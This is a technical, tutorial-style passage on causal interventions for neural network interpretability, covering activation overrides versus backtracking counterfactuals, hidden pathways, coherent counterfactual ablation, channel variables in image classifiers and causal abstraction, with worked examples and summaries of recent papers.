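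To measure how much such choices matter, Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a compressed version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Matching interventions on both versions replaced some activations with those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, the two versions gave the same answer 98.4% of the time. At 50%, they agreed only 55.9% of the time. Whether the compressed version is faithful therefore depends on how many activations we choose to replace.

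An average also has sampling error, unlike the answer for a single deterministic run. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most ε with 95% confidence:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of at most 0.05 requires 738 runs, assuming researchers choose that number in advance. If they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, they will be overconfident. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check and whenever they stop.

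Researchers may also want to focus on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. Asiaee's method corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting the results. If researchers test one kind of intervention twice as often as Π specifies, each of those results counts half as much.

Asiaee applied the method to circuits in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Asiaee altered the prompt to disrupt this behaviour, then restored the activations of selected attention heads from the original run. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name, and restoring only 3 recovered 96.4%, each with an uncertainty of about half a percentage point. More runs could measure the difference more precisely, but Asiaee acknowledges that precision does not establish whether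 an explanation captures the right causal structure.

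## Overriding an activation or changing the input

"If this unit had been off" can mean two things. Pearl's action step keeps the input and overrides the unit. The other reading leaves the network unaltered and looks for a similar input on which the unit is off. For the small network, whose output is y = 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃, the two readings give different answers for the input (3, 1).

| | Original run | Override h₁ | Change the input |
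|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (h₁, h₂, h₃) | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 2) |
| y | 6 | 2 | 0 |

No input produces the state (0, 3, 1), because h₂ is 3 only when x₁ is 3, h₃ is 1 only when x₂ is 1, and the input (3, 1) makes h₁ equal 2. h₁ is 0 whenever x₂ is at least as large as x₁, and the closest such input to (3, 1) is (2, 2).

The override removes only what h₁ contributes. Changing the input removes the difference between x₁ and x₂, which reaches the output through h₂ and h₃ as well as h₁, so we can't say h₁ caused the whole drop from 6 to 0.

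### Backtracking counterfactuals

In a deterministic world, an event could have turned out differently only if the laws or the starting conditions had been different. Pearl's counterfactuals change a law by replacing one mechanism, while backtracking counterfactuals keep every mechanism and change the starting conditions, which are the values of the exogenous variables. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general definition of the backtracking kind for structural causal models.

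We can compare the two kinds in the model X = U_X, Z = 2X + U_Z and Y = Z + X + U_Y. In our earlier example, X was 1, Z was 3 and Y was 6, so the exogenous variables U_X, U_Z and U_Y were 1, 1 and 2. What would Y have been if Z had been 0?

| What changes | U_X | U_Z | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism of Z (Pearl) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| U_Z only | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| U_X only | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
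| Both, with the smallest total squared change | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

All three backtracking rows obey the original equations, so we need a rule for choosing among them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution over alternative settings of the exogenous variables, given the actual setting. Their procedure also has three steps. It updates the actual and alternative settings together, using the observations and the supposition that Z is 0, then discards the actual setting, and finally computes Y from the alternative one. The answer moves towards 3 if the distribution makes U_X much less likely to change than U_Z, and towards 1.5 if it makes U_Z less likely to change than U_X.

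Some suppositions have no backtracking answer. If Y always copies X, for example, no change to the exogenous variables can make them differ. In the small network, we can't find an input that turns h₁ off while keeping h₂ at 3 and h₃ at 1. An override can produce any combination of activations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that we can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by holding suitable variables fixed.

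People use both kinds of counterfactual. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which most participants did not backtrack when asked about the effects of a counterfactual event, but were more likely to when asked about its causes. They think the two kinds suit different tasks, and that backtracking is useful for diagnosis.

But backtracking has a limitation that matters for interpretability. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models have the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever they assign the same values to all variables for every setting of U. The arrows between the variables make no difference. Suppose that the inputs are never negative, like the brightness of a pixel, and consider a second network with the same three hidden units but a different output:

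$$y = 2\max(0,\; h_2 - h_3) + h_2 - h_3.$$

This network ignores h₁ but gives the same output as the first on every input, so changing the input cannot show whether a network uses h₁. For example, changing the input from (3, 1) to (2, 2) lowers the output from 6 to 0 in both. Overriding h₁ distinguishes the two networks, because it lowers the output to 2 in the first and leaves it at 6 in the second.

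### Why unnatural states matter

Overrides have a weakness of their own. A natural activation state is a combination of activations that some real input produces in the unaltered network, and (0, 3, 1) is not one. To see why this matters, we can add a unit to the original small network:

$$g = \max(0,\; h_2 - h_3 - h_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2 - h_3 + 2g.$$

For any input, h₂ − h₃ is at most h₁, so g is always 0 and the network behaves as before. If we override h₁ with 0 on the input (3, 1), however, g becomes 2 and the output is 2 + 4 = 6. This counterfactual is correct, but it isn't evidence of how the network handles ordinary inputs. A researcher who treats it as such might see that the override seems to have no effect and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need h₁.

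*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a part like g a hidden pathway and also shows that unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first activation from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps like this will produce a state outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units.

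Grant and colleagues then examined three methods that researchers commonly use:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations.
- Sparse autoencoders replace activations with a reconstruction built from learned features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in a layer's activations carry a concept, then patches only those.

All three produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than the natural ones differed among themselves.

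Many unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer only uses the difference between two activations, adding 10 to both doesn't affect it. If a later layer only uses the sign of an activation, an unusual size doesn't matter. But Grant and colleagues stress that whether a state is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that has no effect on the final output could still mislead someone who is studying a layer in between.

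Their main example of harm is a small circuit that assigns inputs to class A if the activations of three units sum to more than zero. The third unit is off on all four natural states, and the other two are also off on the class B states. Adding the mean difference between the classes to a class B state turns on only the third unit, with an activation of 0.5. The circuit then outputs A, as the researcher intended, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

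In an extended version of the circuit, the same patch has a delayed effect. The answer also depends on a number that represents context, and the circuit answers C when this number is high enough. On natural states, the threshold is at least 1.25, but the patch lowers it to 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

Avoiding unnatural states altogether would also throw away information, as the network that ignores h₁ showed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied what researchers miss by patching one place at a time. Suppose unit a feeds unit b, and b is a linear function of a. Patching a moves the state (a, b) along a straight line, and patching b moves it along another line on which a keeps its original value. Two explanations that agree on both lines will fit all the results,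 even if they disagree everywhere else.

For two such units, a cubic formula for the output has 10 coefficients, and single patches leave 3 of the 10 dimensions undetermined. For five units, they leave 40 of 56 undetermined. Kadu and colleagues therefore forced two attention heads in GPT-2 Small into combinations that single patches don't reach. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect on the output by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This suggests that the later head's effect still holds when the earlier head changes, although Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

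### Detecting hidden pathways

In a real network, researchers usually can't check whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway, because they don't know which pathways exist. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

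Each planted unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers entering a later layer and becomes active only when that sum exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold higher than the sum reached on any of their prompts. The 24 units planted in each configuration therefore stayed inactive in ordinary runs, and the model's answers didn't change. An intervention could still activate them by pushing the later layer into an unusual state.

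After each intervention, Liu and Chen compared the outputs with the planted pathways on and off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They did this for 1,405,500 interventions, including ordinary activation patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS, across 928 configurations.

Measuring how far the patched activations are from natural ones was a poor way to detect such cases. Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one (its AUC). Guessing scores 0.5. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task.

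A score below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. Distance also does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, because it does not measure how later layers process them.

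A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. This variation is a problem for tools that rely on the measure, such as *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for analysing networks that score text for human preferences. The library labels a patch "pernicious" if it has a high Mahalanobis distance and a large effect. Liu and Chen's evidence suggests that this rule could miss many wrong-mechanism successes.

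Liu and Chen propose testing the later layers instead. Their test reruns the intervention while keeping each later unit within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the small network with the extra unit, g is always 0 in natural runs, so the test would hold it at 0. The output after the override would then fall from 6 to 2, revealing the hidden pathway.

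Three of the four types of planted pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges, and the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on these. This is partly a result of the experiment's design. When a pathway consists of new units that are normally inactive, holding them at zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success.

The fourth type was much harder to detect. It spread its effect over 128 existing units and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual. The same is true of the state (0, 3, 1), whose three activations are each ordinary on their own. On the three larger models, the test scored only 0.39 to 0.70. A variant that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. On the pronoun task,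 it scored only 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.48 for Qwen, so detecting these pathways remains an open problem.

Interventions that researchers optimise for success are especially likely to work through hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with one of the three more visible types present, the planted units produced most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes. In GPT-2 Small, a training penalty on unnatural later activations cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. When they used the penalty but barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes on the pronoun task still depended mostly on hidden pathways.

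Results were more reassuring in the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successes with ordinary patches, mean-difference patches and unrestricted DAS depended heavily on later units leaving their natural ranges. The main exception was in Qwen. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from only the strongest directions, about 30% of DAS's successes on verb agreement had this dependence (49 of 154 in one setting). They call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, there is no known answer to compare them with.

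Liu and Chen ran the same check on models with planted pathways, where they knew the answer. It caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the three visible types and at most 2.6% of the fourth. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions rarely push units out of range on these tasks, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations.

### Replacing a whole layer

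One compromise is to keep the input but replace all of a layer's activations with those that another input naturally produces. In the small network, replacing (2, 3, 1) with (0, 2, 2) gives an output of 0, the same as for the input (2, 2), because the output depends only on that layer's activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies a similar idea to larger networks. It fits a curved surface to a layer's natural activations and moves along that surface instead of in a straight line.

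In a language model, a state that is natural for one layer and position can conflict with what the model has computed at other positions. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a layer's activations, recreates the state the model would naturally use for a task. If it did, transplanting the natural activation at that layer should also work, but this produced less than 2% of the gain from patching all the remaining layers. Steering by a natural amount was similarly weak. An intervention can therefore change the output as intended without reproducing the natural state.

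### Coherent counterfactual ablation

Michael Bleher takes the other approach in *The Tangled Web They Weave* and changes the input. His method, coherent counterfactual ablation, gradually alters an input until a chosen unit, or group of units, is off. Every state along the way is one that the network can produce by itself. To turn off h₁ on the input (3, 1), the method works as follows:

1. **Find the Jacobian.** This is a table of how fast each chosen activation changes as each input number changes. Raising x₁ by 1 raises h₁ by 1, and raising x₂ by 1 lowers it by 1, so the Jacobian is J = (1, −1).
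2. **Find the smallest input change.** We could lower h₁ by 1 by lowering x₁ by 1 or by raising x₂ by 1. The shortest move lowers x₁ by 0.5 and raises x₂ by 0.5.
3. **Follow the path to zero.** Take a small step in that direction, recompute the Jacobian, and repeat until h₁ is 0.

In general, the direction of each step is

$$v = J^{+}u,$$

where u lists how fast each chosen activation should fall, and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which picks the shortest input change that achieves this. If no input change achieves it exactly, the pseudoinverse gives the closest approximation.

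| Share of h₁ removed | Input | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | y | y if we override h₁ instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Half | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 2.5, 1.5) | 3 | 4 |
| All | (2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 |

For a group of units, the method lowers all the active ones at the same rate. To turn off h₁ and h₂ together, it lowers x₁ from 3 to 0 and keeps x₂ at 1. The final state is (0, 0, 1), with an output of −1. Overriding both units produces the same state, so an override is sometimes natural.

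The path here ends at the nearest input with h₁ off. That won't always happen, because the method takes the shortest step at each point without accounting for later steps. Bleher also notes that a path can get stuck where a unit switches on or off, even if the network has a suitable state elsewhere.

Bleher writes that these ablations "implement exactly these three steps" (abduction, action and prediction). The method fits abduction and prediction, since it starts from the recorded input and runs the network forward. It does not fit the action step, because it changes the inputs instead of replacing the mechanism of h₁. The inputs are the exogenous variables here, so the method is a form of backtracking by the definition in von Kügelgen and colleagues. It measures closeness by the length of each input step.

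The difference affects what the results mean. Bleher applies the method to a set of inputs and draws an arrow from the ablated neurons to any other neuron whose activation changes by more than a fixed margin. In the small network, turning off h₁ this way changes h₂ from 3 to 2 and h₃ from 1 to 2, although h₁ feeds neither of them. Some of the arrows in his experiments even go from the second layer back to the first, whereas in Pearl's framework overriding a later unit can't change an earlier one.

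Bleher explains that a backward arrow means the later neuron can't switch off unless its inputs also fall. This is useful for knowing which neurons change together, but it is weaker than a causal link from one neuron to another. In the second network, for example, this method would find that turning off h₁ lowers the output, even though the output doesn't depend on h₁.

### Results on networks with two inputs

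Bleher tested the method on networks that take the coordinates of a point and classify it by quadrant. He designed two of the networks by hand, so he knew how they worked. In one, each of the four first-layer neurons detects whether a coordinate is positive or negative, and each second-layer neuron combines two of these signals. For every quadrant, the first four arrows to appear as the ablation progressed ran in both directions between that quadrant's second-layer neuron and the two sign detectors it relies on.

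The method also looks for larger groups, in which turning off several neurons together changes another one. It missed an obvious group, made up of the neuron for the upper right quarter and the two detectors it jointly depends on. A point is in that quarter only if both coordinates are positive. The method missed this group because it tests a group only if it has already found arrows between the members, and turning off one detector doesn't affect the other. The test also doesn't check whether the joint effect is more than the separate effects would predict.

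Trained networks produced more and larger groups than the handmade ones, with up to five neurons in a group. But networks with random weights, which got only about a quarter of the points right, often produced just as many groups, so this difference may not mean that training creates complicated joint representations. The table gives the totals for the design with four neurons in the first layer, counting single neurons, arrows and larger groups.

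| Quarter of the plane | Handmade | Trained | Three untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| Upper left | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| Lower left | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| Lower right | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

In five of the twelve comparisons, the untrained network had a higher total than the trained one. In a second design, which had three neurons in the first layer, the trained network always had the higher total, though once by only 346 to 327. Bleher concludes that neither the number of groups nor their size shows that a network learned the structure.

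The search for groups also gets large quickly, because the number of candidates with k neurons to turn off and one to observe grows as N to the power k + 1, where N is the number of internal neurons. A network with 8 internal neurons has 6,720 candidates in which four neurons affect a fifth. A network with 1,000 has 999,000 candidate arrows and about a billion candidates in which two neurons affect a third. The method tests far fewer in practice because it skips groups whose smaller parts have failed, and no step needed more than 104 tests in a large set of trials on the handmade networks. Bleher still considers the full search suitable only for small networks, and suggests restricting it to neurons of interest or treating groups of neurons as single units.

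This growth comes from searching for all the groups. Turning off one chosen unit on one input needs only a single path, so this should be feasible in much larger networks.

### Image networks

No published work appears to have tested coherent counterfactual ablation on an image network. Bleher names larger networks and natural data as the next steps. The main difficulty may be that some attainable states aren't natural. His method allows any list of input numbers, and most lists of pixel values don't look like photographs.

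A small change in pixel values can greatly affect a network while being almost invisible to people. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) notes that this usually happens when researchers optimise an image to activate a unit and require it to stay close to the original. The smallest change that turns a unit off would probably also be almost invisible. We would then learn how the network responds to faint pixel patterns, but little about how it responds to a similar photograph without the feature that the unit detects.

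Changing the input doesn't rule out hidden pathways either. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to add a unit that is inactive on natural images but active on images optimised to excite a neuron. Adding the unit did not change the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, but it let the researchers control what the optimised images looked like.

*Feature Accentuation* presents the image method most similar to Bleher's. It alters a natural image to raise a unit's activation and penalises large changes to the activations in an earlier layer. To check whether the network processed the altered images normally, the researchers compared their internal activations with those of natural images of the same class. On average, the altered images' activations correlated more strongly with those of the natural images than the natural images' activations did with each other, which was not true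 of conventional optimised images. This is encouraging, but a high average correlation could still hide a few units that are active only on altered images. The method also strengthens units instead of turning them off.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also alters images to increase a chosen neuron's activation, and uses the results for visual comparisons. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) computed backtracking counterfactuals for handwritten digits and faces, but they used a model of how the images arise rather than the hidden units of a classifier.

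*LINE* (2026) comes closer to testing what happens to a unit when the cause of its activation is removed. It identifies the concept that a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 seems to detect, uses an image-editing model to remove that concept from a photograph, and measures how far the neuron's activation falls. The editing model sometimes left part of the concept in place or changed unrelated parts of the picture, so a person had to check the results. Some edited images also differed in resolution from the originals, which could lower the activation even if the edit had removed nothing relevant.

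## Choosing the variables: neurons, channels and concepts

The examples so far have mostly treated each unit as a variable. That works in a small network, but an image classifier can have hundreds of thousands of units in one layer, and a single unit is rarely interpretable on its own. A useful explanation needs variables that people can understand, but those that are easiest to set tend to be the hardest to interpret.

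### Pixels, positions, channels and directions

A typical classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small filters over the image. ResNet18, a widely used classifier, has 64 filters in this layer, each with 147 weights that cover a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Each filter is applied at 112 by 112 positions and produces one activation at each. This grid of 12,544 activations is a channel, and the 64 channels together have 802,816 activations.

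| Candidate variable | How many | How to set one | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 150,528 | Change one number | One colour's brightness at one point |
| Single activation | 802,816 | Change one number | How well a pattern matches one patch |
| Channel | 64 | Change 12,544 activations together | A pattern anywhere in the image |
| Direction across channels | Unlimited, but at most 64 independent ones at once | Change several channels in fixed proportions | A mixture of patterns |

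Pixels make poor variables for an explanation because objects move. If a bicycle shifts ten pixels to the left, most of the pixel values around it change, but the picture still shows the same bicycle. A single activation has the same problem because it covers only one patch of the image. A channel is a better variable because its filter responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

Switching off a channel is a joint intervention. If x_p is the patch at position p, the activation there is

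$$a_p = \max(0,\; w \cdot x_p + b),$$

where w · x_p is the weighted sum of the values in the patch. The same w and b appear in all 12,544 equations. Switching off the channel replaces every one of these equations with a_p = 0. Setting w and b to zero would do the same thing, so in this special case editing the shared weights and overriding the activations are equivalent.

As with redundant units, we can't predict the effect of switching off several positions together by switching them off one at a time. The next step in ResNet18 keeps only the largest activation in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. If two of the nine activations are 5 and the rest are 0, zeroing either one leaves the maximum at 5, but zeroing both lowers it to 0.

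A whole channel can also be too coarse a variable. If a photograph contains two bicycles, switching off a wheel channel affects both. *GAN Dissection* (2018), a study of networks that generate images, intervened on chosen channels at chosen positions. It forced those activations on or off and measured the average effect on how much of an object, such as trees, appeared. Switching off more tree channels removed more of the trees.

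Classifiers can depend on groups of channels too. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. For each class, the researchers took 100 images that the network classified correctly and switched off the 8 channels they had matched most closely to that class. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, but switching off 8 random channels lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. For deer, switching off the chosen channels lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points more than switching off random ones.

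A concept may also correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of channels. Suppose two channels have activations (2, 1) at some position on one image and (0, 5) on another, and the direction of interest is r = (0.6, 0.8). The level along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 on the first image and 4 on the second. To give the first image the second image's level, we add the difference along r:

$$(2, 1) + (4 - 2) \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6).$$

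Both channels have changed, but the level along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 1. If we count directions as the variables, we have therefore set one variable and left the other alone. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extended the theory of interventions to operations like this, in which each unit's new value depends on its old one.

### An early causal model of filters

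In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built one of the first structural causal models with convolutional filters as its variables. They wanted to predict how much a network's accuracy would fall if a given filter were removed, without retraining the network for each removal.

Their graph had an arrow from every filter in one layer to every filter in the next. They reduced each filter's grid of activations to one number, its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared activations). They then fitted a regression to predict each filter's norm from the norms in the previous layer. They could not have used a table of probabilities, because 256 parent filters have about 10⁷⁷ combinations of values even if each value is only yes or no. To include some interventions in the data, they randomly switched off 10% of the filters in a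 layer and recorded the effect on later layers.

As a check, they classified images using only the regressions and compared the accuracy with that of the original network.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |
| LeNet5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |

Narendra and colleagues considered these results satisfactory, but a good model of a network should reproduce its mistakes. The causal model of LeNet5 was right more often than LeNet5, so the two disagreed on at least 12.4% of the images. ResNet32 and its causal model disagreed on at least 19.7%. The similar accuracy of VGG19 and its causal model is more encouraging, but similar accuracy on ordinary images doesn't show that a network and its model respond alike when someone switches off a filter.

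The norm does not record where a pattern occurred. A channel whose only nonzero activation is 3 has a norm of 3 whether that activation is at the top left or the bottom right, but filters in the next layer may respond differently to the two cases, so there may be no equation that gives the next norm from the previous ones. An even simpler summary, which recorded only whether each norm was unusually high, did worse. The best individual equations were 98.7% accurate on average, yet the whole model classified images less accurately than guessing.

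Later work keeps the filter as a variable but intervenes on the network directly. *CausAdv* (2024) describes a method that removes filters one at a time from a classifier's last convolutional layer and counts a filter as causal if the probability of the predicted class falls. This avoids the regression errors but can miss a filter if others compensate for its removal.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction relates a network to a much smaller, high-level causal model whose variables have a clear meaning. It requires a map that specifies which activations hold each variable, and the network and the model must agree when we intervene on matching variables.

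*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this to an image task. Each image contains four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: the top right if it is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9. The high-level model has one variable for each digit and an equation that selects the answer by this rule. The network was a ResNet18, and the map assigned a quarter of an early layer to each digit.

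To test the map, the researchers used interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it has on another input. This means patching activations in the network and replacing one digit in the high-level model. Copying a value from a real run helps because we know what it should represent. Activations from an image with an 8 in that position should represent an 8, but if we set an activation to 7.3, we can't tell from the high-level model which digit that represents.

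Suppose the first image has a 5 at the top left, a 2 at the top right, a 7 at the bottom left and a 3 at the bottom right. The pointer selects the bottom left, so the answer is 7. The second image has 8, 4, 1 and 6 in the same positions. We copy one variable at a time from the second image into the run on the first. The network outputs in this table are invented.

| Variable copied | High-level model | Network | Match? |
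|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (5 becomes 8) | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Top right (2 becomes 4) | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Bottom left (7 becomes 1) | 1 | 7 | No |
| Bottom right (3 becomes 6) | 7 | 7 | Yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with matching outputs}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}.$$

Here it is 3/4, or 75%. If it is 100% over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network for these interventions. Usually there are too many pairs to test, so researchers estimate the percentage from a sample.

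A network can give the right answer to every input and still score below 100%. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, \qquad \text{true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.$$

This works for all four inputs. Suppose instead that h₁ represents p and h₂ represents q. On the input (0, 1), h₂ is 0.5. Replacing h₁ with its value on the input (1, 0), which is 0.45, makes the sum 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The same swap in the high-level model gives p = 1 and q = 1, so that model outputs "true". The two outputs differ on 6 of the 32 such swaps, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

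In the digit task, the training images left out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, while the test images included them. After ordinary training, the network answered 99.1% of the training images correctly and none of the test images. Its interchange intervention accuracy was 88.8% on training images and 20.6% on test images. The researchers then trained a network to also give the right outputs after swaps. This network answered 93.9% of the test images correctly and had an interchange intervention accuracy of 94.9% on them.

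These scores are weaker evidence than they may seem that the network has identified the digits at this layer. The layer comes very early in the network, and each quarter of it depends mostly on the same quarter of the image, so swapping a quarter of the layer is close to pasting a different digit into the picture. A network that handles pasted pictures correctly would score well even if it had not yet identified any digits at that layer. A network trained on pasted pictures instead of internal swaps scored 92% on test images.

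In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found a similar problem in GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to add three numbers. A high-level model with the total as its only intermediate variable scored 100% at every layer. But up to layer 4, they could also find each number separately, which suggests that the network had not added them yet. The swap worked there because it carried over all the information needed for the answer. More specific hypotheses were more informative. For example, a model that first adds two of the numbers was only partly accurate in the middle layers.

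### Maps that can align anything

The digit task used a fixed map. Researchers often have to search for one, and distributed alignment search does this by learning a rotation of the activations that makes swaps succeed as often as possible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function. They proved that a network can then match any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

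- It is possible to list all the inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network has memorised the answer to every four-digit image. Its activations differ from image to image, so a complicated enough map can identify the image, look up its pointer digit and store that digit as a separate variable. After we swap in another pointer, the reverse map computes the new answer and sets the activations so that the network outputs it. Every swap succeeds, but only because the map follows the pointer, since the network itself has just memorised answers.

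The assumptions don't hold for every network. In our small network with three hidden units, the inputs (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) turn off all three units, so no map could tell them apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. Image classifiers may discard more information through steps such as keeping only the largest of nine activations.

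Their experiments show that flexible maps are also a practical problem. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the variables for the separate comparisons became harder to find in the network's third layer. With a flexible map that was itself a neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even when the network being studied had random weights.

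The results were more extreme for language models completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to". Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do this task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The most plausible explanation is that the map had learned to do the task itself. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy with a rotation rose during training roughly as the model improved, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

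Even with a flexible map, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item before comparing anything, although further tests suggested that a larger map would have done better. In the sentence task, a map trained on one set of names failed on a different set.

### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system runs any program. They reply that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps. They are willing to allow any map for a minimal sense of implementation, since even a strange map gives a researcher control over the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation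 should also predict what the network will do in new situations.

The failure on new names supports this reply, and Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation matters. But the test has to be demanding, because the maps for untrained language models did work on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. For the digit task, a researcher could learn a map with some pointer digits and test it with others.

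Another response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This is partly justified because each layer starts by computing weighted sums, so later units can easily use information that lies along a direction. In a 2025 study that Geiger and colleagues cite, variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

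However, linear maps can miss real variables. Some small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, so several symbols can share the same directions, and a linear map could not separate them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide case by case which maps to use, and admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition favouring linear ones.

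Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but sends nothing to later layers. Let g be this unit's value, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be another activation that makes the verb plural when it is above 0, and suppose it is −0.5 in every sentence because all the subjects are singular.

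If we swap values along the diagonal direction between g and n, copying from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 1 to both activations. This changes the state from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5) and makes the verb plural. The opposite swap keeps the verb singular. A researcher who tested only these swaps would find that the results perfectly match the false rule that women take plural verbs.

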